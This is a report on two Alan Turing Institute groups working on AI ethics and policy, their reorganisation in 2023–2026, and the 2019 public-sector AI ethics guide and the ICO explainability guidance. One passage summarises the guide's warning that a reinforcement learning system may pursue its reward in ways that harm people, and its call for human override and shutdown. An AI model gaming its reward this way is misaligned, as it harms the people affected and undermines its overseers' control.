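# Safe and Ethical AI and the Public Policy Programme at the Alan Turing Institute: how they divided the work and reached UK government

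## The two programmes and what each was set up to do

The Alan Turing Institute, usually called the Turing in British research, is Britain's national research centre for artificial intelligence (AI) and data science. It is a charity with offices in the British Library in London. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) founded it in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds university research. EPSRC had run an open competition beforehand, according to the institute's *Annual Report 2021–22*. Eight more universities joined in 2018.

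Most of the Turing's income is public money. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) gives its total income as £49.0m in the year to March 2025. Research councils provided £22.7m, nearly all of it from EPSRC, and £14.4m came through a subsidiary that handles the institute's defence and security partnership. Defence was already the institute's second-largest source of income, after the research councils, before ministers asked it to do more defence work.

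From 2018 two groups at the Turing worked on the ethics and safety of AI. Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, led technical research under the name Safe and Ethical AI. Helen Margetts, a political scientist at Oxford, directed the Public Policy Programme, which was meant to help government use data science and AI and to work out the ethics of doing so. No known document sets out a division of work between them, so what follows relies on stated aims, job titles, staffing and accounts, and some of it is inference.

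### Weller and Margetts

Weller arrived first. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group announced his appointment in *Dr Adrian Weller appointed as Programme Director for Artificial Intelligence* (10 February 2018). He had held senior jobs in finance before returning to research. The Centre for Human-Inspired AI's *Adrian Weller* lists explainability (whether a person can understand how a system works or why it gave a particular output), fairness, robustness, privacy and safety among his interests. Researchers can try to define most of these mathematically and then test a model for them.

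Margetts followed three months later, when the Turing launched the Public Policy Programme on 9 May 2018. She had run the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, since 2011. According to her institute profile, *Professor Helen Margetts*, she took a mathematics degree and worked as a programmer and systems analyst at Rank Xerox before returning to university in 1989 to study politics. She told Pearson, in *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*, that nobody on her master's course in politics ever mentioned computers. She assumed that government must have large systems somewhere, and wanted to find out where they were and how they were shaping government.

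Margetts and Weller differed less than the labels "social scientist" and "engineer" suggest. Margetts had written code for a living, and Weller had experience outside universities. He also sat on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body.

### The Public Policy Programme

The Turing was already advising government before Margetts's appointment, and the ethics side of the programme partly continued existing work. The institute's Data Ethics Group led research on the ethical and social effects of data science and AI. Working with that group, the institute was advising the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on the new CDEI. It was also a founding partner of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data ethics research body that the Nuffield Foundation was about to launch, and had begun work with the data protection regulator on how to explain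 AI decisions. The Oxford Internet Institute's launch announcement, *OII’s Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme* (2018), describes these activities and presents the programme as building on them.

Cosmina Dorobantu, who founded the programme with Margetts and was its deputy director, set out four aims in *Rethink government with data science and AI*, a set of slides from about the end of 2019. The programme would use data science and AI to inform policymaking and to improve the provision of public services. It would also build ethical foundations for using these tools in policymaking, and contribute to the policy that governs them. The first two aims concern government as a user of the technology, the fourth concerns government as its regulator, and the third applies to both roles.

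According to Dorobantu, the team arrived at these aims by meeting hundreds of policymakers and asking which questions worried them most, why they could not answer them, and whether the Turing could help. The team also asked what data and in-house expertise each body had access to, and considered the likely social impact and the ethics. Dorobantu does not explain in the slides how the team ranked the answers. Seventy public bodies also approached the programme for help: 13 government departments, 8 non-ministerial departments, 26 agencies and other public bodies, 9 local authorities, 8 police forces and 6 groups described in the slides as high profile. Eight of the seventy were regulators.

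A staff of seven ran the programme. Their backgrounds were in political science, economics, finance, philosophy and ethics, law, public policy and international relations. The absence of computer science fits Dorobantu's description of the job as linking government to the Turing's community of AI researchers. The seven set up and oversaw more than 25 projects, and over 65 academics from ten universities did the research. One project modelled how governments in developing countries set their spending priorities. Others measured online hate speech and forecast air quality in London. The programme's 2019 guide to AI ethics for the public sector also came out of these projects.

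Dorobantu argued that academics should do this work, rather than civil servants or contractors, because governments lack expertise, cannot match private salaries, struggle to judge what they buy from outside and remember past IT disasters. A count of LinkedIn profiles in October 2019 found 37 data scientists at the Department for Education and one at the Department of Health and Social Care. This measure is crude because it misses anyone without a profile, but such a large gap suggests that some departments had very little capacity of their own.

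The programme had grown to about 50 researchers by the time Dorobantu gave an interview to UKAuthority, a news site about public-sector technology. It had enough spare capacity to respond fairly quickly when a public body needed help, and it did some projects for free. Dorobantu said her researchers wanted to build something once, train the officials and hand it over, unlike a consultancy that builds the same system for twenty departments. All of the programme's funding came from public sources, most of it from EPSRC, according to the declaration of interests in Margetts's profile at the Oxford Internet Institute.

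Some of the work also drew on a neighbouring programme, AI for science and government, which the Turing set up in 2018 with a grant from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body to which EPSRC belongs. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2020–21* describes the grant, and a year later the institute credited its online safety research to both programmes. Credit for the Turing's work for government can therefore belong to two programmes, even when the work looks like that of one team.

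The same interview shows how the ethical aim could restrain the practical ones. The first benefit that Dorobantu's slides listed for government was early intervention for children at risk. When she was later asked about local authorities that wanted to use machine learning for this, she said she was "nowhere near convinced" that the data or the tools were good enough, and she would not offer to build such a system. She said that minorities were over-represented in the records, that a middle-class white child in danger was less likely to appear in them, and that the data captured a family's risks but none of its strengths.

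### What Safe and Ethical AI formally was

Weller's biographies give much less detail about his programme, with no list of aims like Margetts's four, no headcount and no named clients. It is fairly safe to infer from his research interests that the natural users of the work were other machine learning researchers and the people who build AI systems, and that government used it indirectly.

The rank of Safe and Ethical AI within the institute is also uncertain. As Programme Director for AI, Weller held the same kind of post as Margetts. But the Centre for Science and Policy's biography of Weller, *Programme Director for Artificial Intelligence (AI), Alan Turing Institute*, lists Safe and Ethical AI separately from that post. It describes Weller as programme director and "also a Turing Fellow leading work on safe and ethical AI", with the phrase in lower case and no directorship attached. More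 than 400 academics were Turing Fellows in September 2019, so the fellowship implies no particular standing. The wording suggests a strand of research within the AI programme more than a second programme equal to Margetts's.

Weller's University of Cambridge biography, undated but still online in July 2026, omits the programme directorship and describes him as head of "Safe and Ethical AI", now with the name capitalised. The Turing's 2021–22 report lists Sethu Vijayakumar, a roboticist at Edinburgh, as Programme Co-Director for AI. The title implies at least one other co-director, who may or may not have been Weller.

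That report contains ten research highlights, each labelled with the programmes behind it. The labels include "Public policy" and "Artificial intelligence" but not Safe and Ethical AI. Even the highlight on trustworthy AI, which concerns advice to the CDEI, is labelled with the finance and economics programme. Ten highlights are a small selection and prove little, but they are consistent with the early biography.

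In the Turing's accounts, however, the trustees did call it a programme, and it had its own money. At the end of March 2025 the institute held £0.6m in a designated fund (reserves that trustees set aside for a purpose) for its "safe and ethical AI programme", down from £0.8m a year earlier. The amount was small for an institute that spent £58.1m that year. But a fund balance is not an annual budget, and Weller also held a separate fellowship in trustworthy machine learning, so the group's real spending could have been larger.

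Safe and Ethical AI most likely began as a strand of the AI programme under Weller's direction, and later acquired a name and a modest fund without becoming an organisation on the scale of the Public Policy Programme. There is not enough evidence to describe the two as equal halves of the Turing's ethics work.

Safe and Ethical AI's position became less clear after Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, took charge of a new programme called AI Foundations. Mark Girolami, the Turing's chief scientist, announced the move some time after the government published its National AI Strategy in 2021. *Expansion of AI at the Alan Turing Institute*, the announcement from Oxford's Department of Computer Science, calls the programme an "overarching work strand" and mentions neither Weller nor Safe and Ethical AI. "Overarching" might mean that Wooldridge's programme was to absorb the existing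 AI research, but one adjective in a press notice is weak evidence for that.

By 2025 Safe and Ethical AI had no visible place in the Alan Turing Institute's plans. The institute described its research under three headings (defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health), supported by fundamental research and a policy function. The only mission it described under fundamental research was about modelling physical systems. Weller was not on the science executive team. The group may still exist, since the fund had money left in March 2025 and Cambridge still presented Weller as the group's head in mid-2026. But the money could have been sitting unused and the Cambridge biography could have been out of date, so neither fact shows that anyone was doing research under that name.

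### Reviews and reorganisation, 2023 to 2026

The first pressure to reorganise came from the institute's funder, EPSRC. An independent panel examined the institute for EPSRC from May to December 2023, and EPSRC published the result in March 2024 as the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute*. The panel found strong evidence of high-quality research, citing the verification of fairness in AI models as one example. That is close to Weller's subject, although the panel's summary does not name the group responsible. The panel also listed five areas of concern: governance, implementation of the strategy, relations with the rest of the field, financial management and operational effectiveness.

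The panel concluded that nobody had defined how the Turing should "feed into and undertake work on behalf of government", a finding that bears directly on both groups. It wanted the institute to be clear whether it gave advice or carried out research commissions, both of which the Public Policy Programme had been doing for five years.

The panel recommended further core funding of at least £15m a year on four conditions: a new governance structure, clarity about what the institute's new strategy would do and achieve, a business plan to implement it, and a five-year financial plan. The strategy, known as Turing 2.0, concentrated on defence, the environment and healthcare, and not on public policy. In May 2024 EPSRC awarded £100m over five years, with annual funding rising from £18m to £22m.

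The Turing then reviewed over 100 projects in its portfolio during 2024–25 and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 of them. Jean Innes, the chief executive at the time, wrote that this was no reflection on the quality of the work. She did not name the projects, so her account does not show how many belonged to Margetts or to Weller.

Margetts left in June 2025. In July, Peter Kyle, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, wrote to the Turing's chair, Douglas Gurr, asking the institute to focus on defence, national security and sovereign capability. Its other activity, he wrote, "would need to be reoriented" to support this. The letter pushed the institute further in a direction it had already taken. By the Turing's own account, the decisions behind the loss of the 78 projects were made in the financial year that ended in March 2025, in response to the earlier review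 and EPSRC's conditions. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* treats the loss as a result of Kyle's letter, which came after those decisions.

In a response on 15 August, the Turing agreed to "step up" its defence work, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Innes resigned later that month. On 3 September a member of the House of Lords asked the government for its view of the "potential closure" of the Public Policy Programme, given that both co-directors had recently left, and how closure would affect the Turing's charitable mission. The question did not name the co-directors, but one was Margetts and the other was presumably Dorobantu.

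Lord Vallance, the minister who replied on 19 September, neither confirmed nor denied the closure (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). He referred to the 2024 review, said the Turing was consulting on doing fewer projects, and added that as an independent organisation it was handling the matter internally. In another answer a day earlier, also on Parallel Parliament, he had said that government was working closely with UKRI and the Turing to deliver the secretary of state's vision. Government seems to have left the decision about a single programme to the institute, but not decisions about the institute's overall direction.

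With both leaders gone and no place for it in the new structure, the Public Policy Programme had ended in practice by the autumn of 2025. A formal decision to close it may exist, but no public one is known, and neither the minister nor the Turing's report for 2024–25 announced a closure. The report describes a "developing" Digital Society and Policy function, which would respond to demand and call on outside expertise as needed. This resembles the old programme's brokering role, but the report does not call it a successor or name a director for it.

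The Institute's new programme became public at the end of October 2025. Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025) describes a mission to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattack, and reports that Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore, was appointed to advise the board on defence.

UKRI followed up in April 2026 with an independent midterm review of the Turing. UKRI's summary, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, credits the institute with scientific excellence but concludes that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The panel wanted a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. It also called for more transparent governance, the return of external scientific advice, better engagement with stakeholders and an agreed framework for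 value for money. UKRI asked for a plan by September 2026, which would then be independently assessed.

On 30 November 2026, a more favourable review found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). The review may be the assessment UKRI had promised.

### The argument over the Turing's value

By then the Turing had spent several years defending its existence. In July 2025 the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, argued that the institute had to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up" to play a credible part in British AI (UKTN, *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank*, 2025). EPSRC's panel had earlier heard milder criticism. Some researchers thought a single university could have done much of the Turing's work, and some saw the institute as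 a competitor, but others told the panel the opposite.

A Turing employee who had consulted colleagues told the journalist Packer, in *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, that a single focus on defence was "too narrow", because AI is useful across many national priorities and a national institute should work at that scale. The department replied that the Turing relies heavily on public funding, so it was fair for government to have some say in its future.

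These two arguments partly address different questions. An institute can contribute little to the development of AI and still be useful to a police force or a council that has no data scientists, and Margetts and Dorobantu built their programme for bodies like these. But the figures they could cite, such as the seventy organisations that asked for help and the more than 100 that the programme eventually worked with, mostly measure demand and activity, and don't show whether policy or services improved.

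The online safety work comes closer to evidence of an effect. A team in the Public Policy Programme built a dashboard for tracking online abuse, and research commissioned by the media regulator Ofcom used it to track abuse of Premier League footballers on Twitter. Bertie Vidgen, who helped to set up the team, was a specialist adviser to the parliamentary committee on the draft Online Safety Bill. The government accepted 66 of the committee's 127 recommendations. The Alan Turing Institute listed these figures among its highlights for 2021–22, but they do not show which recommendations, if any, Vidgen influenced.

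## The 2019 guide to AI ethics and safety in the public sector

In June 2019 the British government published *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*, a handbook for officials considering building or buying an AI system. Four chapters cover practical matters, such as whether AI suits the problem and how to run the project, and the fifth covers ethics and safety. On the contents page, the government described the fifth chapter as a summary of guidance from the Turing and referred readers to the full text for how to put the recommendations into practice. David Leslie, the ethics fellow in the Public Policy Programme, wrote the full text.

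### How Leslie came to write it

Leslie wrote *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) for civil servants from the start. He presents it as a primer to go with the government's guide, which he calls "the accompanying Guide". So Leslie and officials produced the two documents side by side, rather than officials adopting a finished academic paper.

The Alan Turing Institute's catalogue entry for Leslie's guide lists the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service (GDS) as government partners. The Office for AI coordinated the national AI strategy, and central departments could need GDS's approval before they spent money on AI. Leslie thanks Sebastien Krier and Jacob Beswick at the Office for AI and Bethan Charnley at GDS for helping to complete the work. He also credits data scientists at the Ministry of Justice with shaping its framing. He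 traces his focus on fairness, transparency and accountability partly to the Turing's explainability project with the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

The Public Policy Programme alone paid for the work. Leslie mentions "ambitious deadlines" in the final stages and calls his reviewers' efforts heroic, which suggests that he was working to the government's publication date.

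### From values to paperwork

Leslie arranged his advice in three layers, each more concrete than the last. To see how they work, suppose a council receives more child welfare referrals (reports that a child may be in danger) than its social workers can read in a day, and wants a model to rank them by urgency. Leslie uses a similar system, a risk score for child social care, as his own example of a hard case.

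The first layer consists of four values: respect the dignity of individuals, connect with each other openly and inclusively, care for everyone's wellbeing, and protect justice and the public interest. Leslie calls them the SUM values because they are meant to support, underwrite and motivate responsible work with data. He drew them from medical ethics and human rights. A team should first use them to decide whether to build the system.

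The council's reason to build the model falls under "care", because a child in danger might get help sooner. Under "respect", the team would ask whether parents could find out their score and challenge it. Under "connect", it would ask whether the ranking would reduce contact between social workers and families. Under "protect", it would ask whether poorer families would rank higher just because public bodies hold more records about them.

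Leslie tells teams to discuss how to weigh these values when they conflict, but he doesn't rank them or give a method for weighing them. He promises "well-defined criteria" for judging whether a project is permissible, but the eighteen bullet points under the four values are too broad for that. Two conscientious teams could work through them and reach opposite decisions about the referral model.

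The second layer, the FAST Track principles, is more useful. FAST stands for fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. Leslie treats fairness and sustainability as qualities a system should have, and accountability and transparency as the means of holding its builders to them.

Under fairness he sets a minimum standard, which he calls discriminatory non-harm. It has four conditions:

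- The data are representative, relevant and accurate.
- The model's design contains no unreasonable or morally objectionable variables or inferences.
- The results do not fall unfairly on particular people or groups.
- The staff who use the system have the training to do so without bias.

The referral model has trouble meeting the first two conditions. No database directly records whether a child was in danger, so the model in Leslie's example predicts a substitute, which is whether the authorities removed the child from home within a certain time. But officials decide whether to remove a child. If they treated some families more harshly in the past, the model will learn to do the same, because their biased judgements become the "ground truth" in its training data. The inputs carry a similar risk, because welfare records or earlier referrals can indicate poverty or ethnicity even after the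 team has deleted those fields.

One of Leslie's few firm rules is that a team should avoid a model that uses social or demographic data if the model is too complex for people to check its inferences for discrimination. The team should choose a more transparent one. The council would probably have to use something like a short decision tree rather than a neural network, whose many layers of calculation are hard to follow.

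Leslie's last condition concerns how social workers use the ranking. Some may trust it so much that they stop reading the cases at the bottom, and others may ignore it. He drafted a standard disclaimer to go with every result, to remind staff that the score comes from statistics about a population, not knowledge of the family. Where a system sorts scores into bands, staff should also see the underlying probabilities, because two families in the top band can differ more than two families in separate bands.

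Leslie divides accountability into two parts. Someone must be answerable for each step, from the first design decision to the outcome, and the team must keep records that an auditor could follow. He gives precautions taken before launch priority over remedies applied afterwards.

For sustainability, the council would carry out a stakeholder impact assessment at three stages: while defining the problem, just before launch, and at intervals once the system was running. If it expected significant effects on people, as it surely would here, it should open the first assessment to public comment. It should publish the second before the system went live.

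Transparency means justifying how the team built the system, explaining each result in plain language, and justifying that result. Leslie thinks people need more explanation when more social judgement went into the model. A system that looks for tumours in scans works mostly on image data, so a doctor mainly needs evidence that it is safe and reliable. The referral model uses criminal records, mental health and family history, which places what Leslie calls an "immense" burden on the social worker, who has to relate the score to a particular family's life and decide whether the reasons behind it apply to them.

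The third layer, the process-based governance framework, is a plan for doing all this. For each task, the team sets out who is involved and at what stage, when they will follow it up, and how they will log it. The records go into a single digital process log, part of which the public can read.

By launch the council would have a dataset factsheet, two rounds of the impact assessment, a public statement of its definition of fairness, an ongoing safety self-assessment, a model sheet for social workers and the process log. Leslie allows lighter treatment for low-stakes projects such as spam filters, but a child welfare system would need the full set, which is a lot of work for a public body with few technical staff.

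A bigger weakness is that the team mostly assesses itself. Publication and consultation let outsiders object, but no outside body has to approve the project, and the framework never requires the council to stop it. A council could therefore complete every document in Leslie's framework and still end up with the kind of system that Dorobantu would not offer to build.

### Fairness and safety as technical subjects

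Leslie lists six definitions of a fair outcome that researchers have turned into mathematics. The first four compare groups and the last two compare individuals. Applied to the referral model, they would require the following:

| Definition | Requirement for the referral model |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same share of each group ranks as urgent |
| True positive rate parity | Of the children who are in danger, the same share of each group ranks as urgent |
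| False positive rate parity | Of the children who are not in danger, the same share of each group wrongly ranks as urgent |
| Positive predictive value parity | Of the children ranked as urgent, the same share of each group is in danger |
| Individual fairness | Families in similar relevant circumstances get similar ranks |
| Counterfactual fairness | A family would have got the same rank had it belonged to a different group |

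These requirements can conflict. Suppose the council has 100 referrals from each of two groups, with 40 children in danger in group A and 20 in group B. The model marks three quarters of the children in danger in each group as urgent, 30 in A and 15 in B. It also wrongly marks a quarter of the other children as urgent, 15 in A and 20 in B. Both error rates are the same in the two groups, so the model meets the second and third definitions.

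But it marks 45 children in group A as urgent and only 35 in group B, so it fails the first. It also fails the fourth, because an urgent mark is right 67% of the time in group A (30 out of 45) and 43% in group B (15 out of 35). A family that comes under investigation is much more likely to have done nothing wrong if it is in group B than if it is in group A. Better engineering could reduce the errors, but the model cannot satisfy all four definitions at once while it still makes mistakes and the two groups face different levels of danger.

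Leslie acknowledges "unavoidable trade-offs" between the definitions and does not recommend any of them. He says the team should choose based on the use and what is technically feasible, then publish its choice in plain language as a Fairness Position Statement. He adds that group comparisons need data on protected characteristics such as ethnicity, which a public body may not have or may have only in unreliable form.

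Leaving the choice open is defensible, because whether it is worse to miss a child in danger or to investigate an innocent family is a moral and political question that mathematics cannot settle. But a worked example of one team making the choice would have helped officials more than the list of definitions alone.

Leslie treats safety as the technical side of sustainability and divides it into accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. Accuracy is the share of cases that a model gets right. He warns that this can be the wrong measure when some errors do more harm than others or when the event is rare. If 20 children in 1,000 referrals are in serious danger, a model that marks nobody as urgent is 98% accurate but misses all 20.

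For rare events he suggests precision and recall. Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds, which is zero for the useless model. Precision is the share of the model's alarms that are correct. A team can also give each type of error a weight and judge the model by the weighted total of its errors.

A reliable system behaves exactly as its designers intended. A secure system keeps working, protects private information and resists unauthorised changes, even under attack. A robust system stays reliable and accurate in harsh conditions, including attacks and user errors.

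Leslie then describes the main ways systems fail. The one most likely to affect the council is concept drift, where the world changes after the model is trained and its training no longer matches current conditions. For example, a new rule on when schools must refer a child would immediately change the mix of cases. Other hazards include brittleness (serious mistakes on unfamiliar cases), inputs that an attacker has subtly altered to fool the model, and deliberately corrupted training data.

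He also gives about a page to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Such a system may find a course of action that earns the reward but harms people in ways its programmers did not foresee. He recommends extensive simulation, continuous monitoring, better interpretability and a built-in way for people to override the system or shut it down.

The treatment is sound but introductory. Leslie defines the goals and identifies the dangers, but he sets no thresholds and prescribes no particular tests. He refers readers to their technical team for drift, attacks and corrupted data. This suits a manager who needs to know what to ask and has a technical team that can answer.

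### Credits and citations

Leslie does not name Weller in the acknowledgements, although Weller also worked on fairness, robustness and explainability and Safe and Ethical AI would have been an obvious source of help. Nor does he name Chris Russell, a computer scientist who also worked under the Safe and Ethical AI name and later helped devise the fairness test that Amazon adopted. Leslie thanks Margetts, Dorobantu, his researchers Josh Cowls and Christina Hitrova, and seven reviewers. He also thanks the Data Ethics Group without listing its members, so a colleague of Weller's could have contributed through it.

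Leslie does cite at least four works by Weller and at least four that Russell co-wrote. Three of the Weller works, written with Nina Grgić-Hlača and others, are on fairness in automated decisions, and one is on the problems of transparency. The guide's advice also draws on Russell's work. Counterfactual fairness, the last definition in the table, comes from a 2017 paper by Matt Kusner, Russell and two colleagues. Leslie also recommends counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for them to get another result, and cites a paper on them by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Russell.

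Leslie's citations of these papers show that technical research of the kind Weller's group pursued could reach officials through the Public Policy Programme, with Leslie interpreting it for them. They are not evidence that the two groups worked together. Most of the papers date from 2016 and 2017, before Weller took up his post at the Turing, and Leslie could have found them in any university library.

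### Official standing and influence

The guide advises officials on good practice but has no statutory force. Some of the duties it describes are legally binding, however. Leslie points out that fairness, accountability and transparency are also principles of data protection law, so a team that handles personal data must comply with the legal versions whether or not it follows his. GDS had some power to enforce good practice through its control over spending, but the passage on spending approval in *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector* does not make following Leslie's framework a condition of approval.

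Leslie's influence on the government's text went beyond the ethics chapter. In the opening chapter, officials advise readers to consider whether models are "trained and tested on relevant, accurate, and generalisable datasets" and whether trained users will deploy them "responsibly and without bias". These two points are almost identical in wording to the first and last of Leslie's four fairness conditions. The list omits the middle two, which cover the model's design and its results. An official who relied on it would check the data and the staff training, but not whether the system's decisions harmed one group more than another.

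This is good evidence that Leslie shaped what government told its staff, but it would take records from actual projects to show that any department built a system differently or dropped one as a result.

Officials also had other principles to follow. Leslie designed his guide to supplement the government's existing Data Ethics Framework, and the government's guide refers readers to that framework in one chapter and to the Turing in another. In 2020, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, an independent body that advises the prime minister on ethical standards, criticised the competing sets of principles. Using the same word for different things made the problem worse, since "fairness" could mean Leslie's four conditions, one of his six formal definitions or a legal duty.

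Leslie had promised a workbook "shortly", with case studies and exercises showing how to apply the advice to real projects. The workbook became a series, AI Ethics and Governance in Practice, which the Turing piloted with public bodies and published several years later. The delay mattered because the first guide was weakest on worked examples.

Responsibility for this kind of guidance has since moved within government. On 22 July 2026 the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the adoption of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. GDS moved to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, where it will continue to modernise public services.

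The reorganisation therefore put the two kinds of work behind the 2019 guide, AI strategy and digital services, in separate departments. The Cabinet Office did not say which would be responsible for guidance on AI ethics. The Cabinet Office is more likely because it leads on adoption, but GDS could reasonably claim the parts about building services. Two weeks later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, was still asking where the old department's teams would go, and said their distribution "remains unconfirmed" by ministers (*Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, Civil Service World, 2026).

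## The explainability guidance written with the Information Commissioner's Office

Leslie wrote his guide for civil servants. A year later, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute produced *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), which advises any organisation, public or private, that uses AI to make decisions about people. The 136-page guidance came out of a joint effort called Project ExplAIn.

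### Who began the project

The idea for the guidance came from an independent review of how to expand the British AI industry, published in October 2017 by Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, a technology executive. They recommended that the ICO and the Turing develop a framework for explaining decisions made by AI. In April 2018 the government gave the two bodies that job in its AI Sector Deal, a set of commitments to support the industry. Margetts's Public Policy Programme started a month later and inherited the project, which the launch announcement listed as already under way.

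It is less clear who at the Turing did the earliest work. The Data Ethics Group is the most likely candidate because it led the institute's ethics research at the time, but no known source names it as the ICO's first partner. Weller was also in post by then.

The Public Policy Programme had taken over by the following year. *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, names the programme as the only partner from within the Turing, and Leslie chaired one of the project's meetings with industry. The Turing also drew on academics in data science and AI, whom the report does not name. They could have included Weller or a colleague, but there is no evidence that they did.

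### The citizens' juries

The project team began by asking the public what it wanted, using two citizens' juries. In a citizens' jury, ordinary people hear evidence on a difficult subject for several days before they reach a conclusion. The ICO commissioned the juries jointly with a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester that was studying public attitudes to AI in healthcare.

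In February 2019, two groups of eighteen people met for five days each, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. The organisers chose them to match the population of England by gender, age, ethnicity and education, and to reflect the range of views on automation in a national survey. One expert witness described the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and another covered the law. A third argued for putting accuracy first, and a fourth for putting explanations first.

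The jurors then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, shortlisting job candidates, matching donated kidneys to patients, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each use, they could pick a system that was right 75% of the time and fully explained its decisions, one that was right 85% of the time and partially explained them, or one that was right 95% of the time and gave no explanation.

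For decisions about strokes and kidneys, most jurors chose the most accurate system. They wanted the problem fixed, thought an explanation could come later, and pointed out that patients could not change the medical facts behind the decision. For decisions about jobs and offenders, most chose a system that gave explanations. A rejected candidate could use an explanation to challenge the decision, do better next time or check for bias. No juror thought every AI decision needed an explanation, and only one wanted explanations in situations where a human would not normally give one.

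The hospital result is weaker evidence than it looks. Among 1,000 patients, the most accurate system would make 50 mistakes and the fully explained one 250, so jurors gave up explanations to prevent 200 mistakes. Their choice doesn't show what they would have wanted if explanations had reduced accuracy only slightly, or not at all. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledged that the choice was arguably false because some highly accurate systems can be explained, and that they had told jurors nothing about how robust the systems were.

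Another objection came from some people in industry, who doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being the patient with the wrong diagnosis. This could account for part of the difference between the settings. Jurors wanted explanations in recruitment for the reasons a rejected applicant would, but in the medical cases they seem to have pictured a patient whom the system had helped.

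### Industry's response and the draft

The team held three round tables at the Turing in March 2019, one for data scientists, one for executives, and one for lawyers, consultants and data protection officers. Forty-three of the 57 participants came from the private sector. Executives said some organisations blamed technical difficulty for their failure to explain decisions when the real obstacles were money and staff. Participants also worried that too much detail could alarm people, reveal trade secrets, expose other people's data or help applicants game the system. Some asked the team to separate what the law required from what was merely good practice.

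Hubbard (2019), in *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, promised a public consultation that summer and the final text in the autumn. But the ICO did not publish the draft until December, and allowed comments until 24 January 2020. It received 42 survey responses and 26 other submissions (ICO, 2020). Most respondents found the advice clear, and 26 of the 29 who answered a question about the recommended policies and procedures thought they could produce them. But half of those who answered a question about staff training did not feel confident about carrying out the training. Others said that the technical part was too long for small firms, or that the draft did not adequately address organisations that buy ready-made systems.

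The ICO moved some of the technical material to an annexe, expanded the advice on training and added guidance for buyers. It also renamed the "steps" as "tasks" so that organisations would not feel bound to follow them in order. It declined to discuss the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which it left to separate work on auditing AI. The juries had spent days on that question, and their answers shaped the advice on which explanations to give, but organisations got little help in deciding how much accuracy to give up for an explanation.

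### Six explanations for one rejected applicant

The final guidance has one part for data protection officers and compliance staff, one for technical teams and one for senior managers. Its four principles are to be transparent, be accountable, consider context and reflect on impacts. Its most practical idea is that "an explanation" can mean six different things.

Suppose a woman applies for a job and the company's software rejects her CV. She has good qualifications but spent four years out of paid work, caring for her father. The six types of explanation would give her the following information:

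| Type | What the company would tell her |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the software rejected her, in plain language |
| Responsibility | Who runs the system and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which details the software used from her CV, and what data the company trained it on |
| Fairness | What the company did to prevent bias, and whether similar applicants of another sex or ethnicity got the same result |
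| Safety and performance | How accurate the software is, and whether it worked properly in her case |
| Impact | What the decision means for her, and how the company considered the system's wider effects |

Most of these include a process-based explanation, which covers how the company built and managed the system, and an outcome-based one, which covers what happened to this applicant. The company can give her most of the process-based information before she applies.

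The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute advise organisations to choose which explanations to give first based on the sector, the effect on the person, the type of data, the urgency and the audience. They expect explanations of rationale and responsibility to matter in almost every case. In recruitment they add fairness, because a model might learn from past appointments to favour people who went to all-male schools. For a cancer scan they would put safety and performance ahead of fairness, which fits what the citizens' juries wanted. The remaining explanations go in a second layer, such as a linked web page, for anyone who wants to know more.

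### From a score to a reason

The second part of the guidance sets out six tasks for producing these explanations. The company would first choose its priorities and then check its data for the kinds of bias that Leslie had described. A career gap, for instance, could stand in for sex if more women than men leave work to care for relatives.

The third task is to choose a model and work out how to extract the reasons for its outputs. The ICO and the Turing classify eleven common techniques, including linear regression and decision trees, as broadly interpretable, and four, including neural networks, as "black boxes" that people cannot follow. For social data such as a CV, they advise organisations to prefer an interpretable model.

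With a simple scoring model, the extraction is just arithmetic. Say the software awards 4 points for each relevant qualification and 2 for each year of experience, takes away 3 for each year out of work, and offers an interview at 15 points. The applicant has two qualifications, eight years of experience and a four-year gap:

(2 × 4) + (8 × 2) − (4 × 3) = 12

She missed an interview by 3 points, and the gap lowered her score by 12. The company can also give her a counterfactual explanation, as Leslie had recommended. She would have got an interview if the gap had been only three years, which she cannot change, or if she had one more qualification, which she can work towards. The ICO and the Turing ask organisations to check that their models include features people can change, so that they can give this kind of advice.

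A neural network provides no such sum. The company would need an additional tool, such as a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network. Other tools alter the inputs slightly and measure how the result changes, or estimate how much each input contributed. The company should use both tools that explain her particular result (a local explanation) and tools that show how the model behaves overall (a global explanation).

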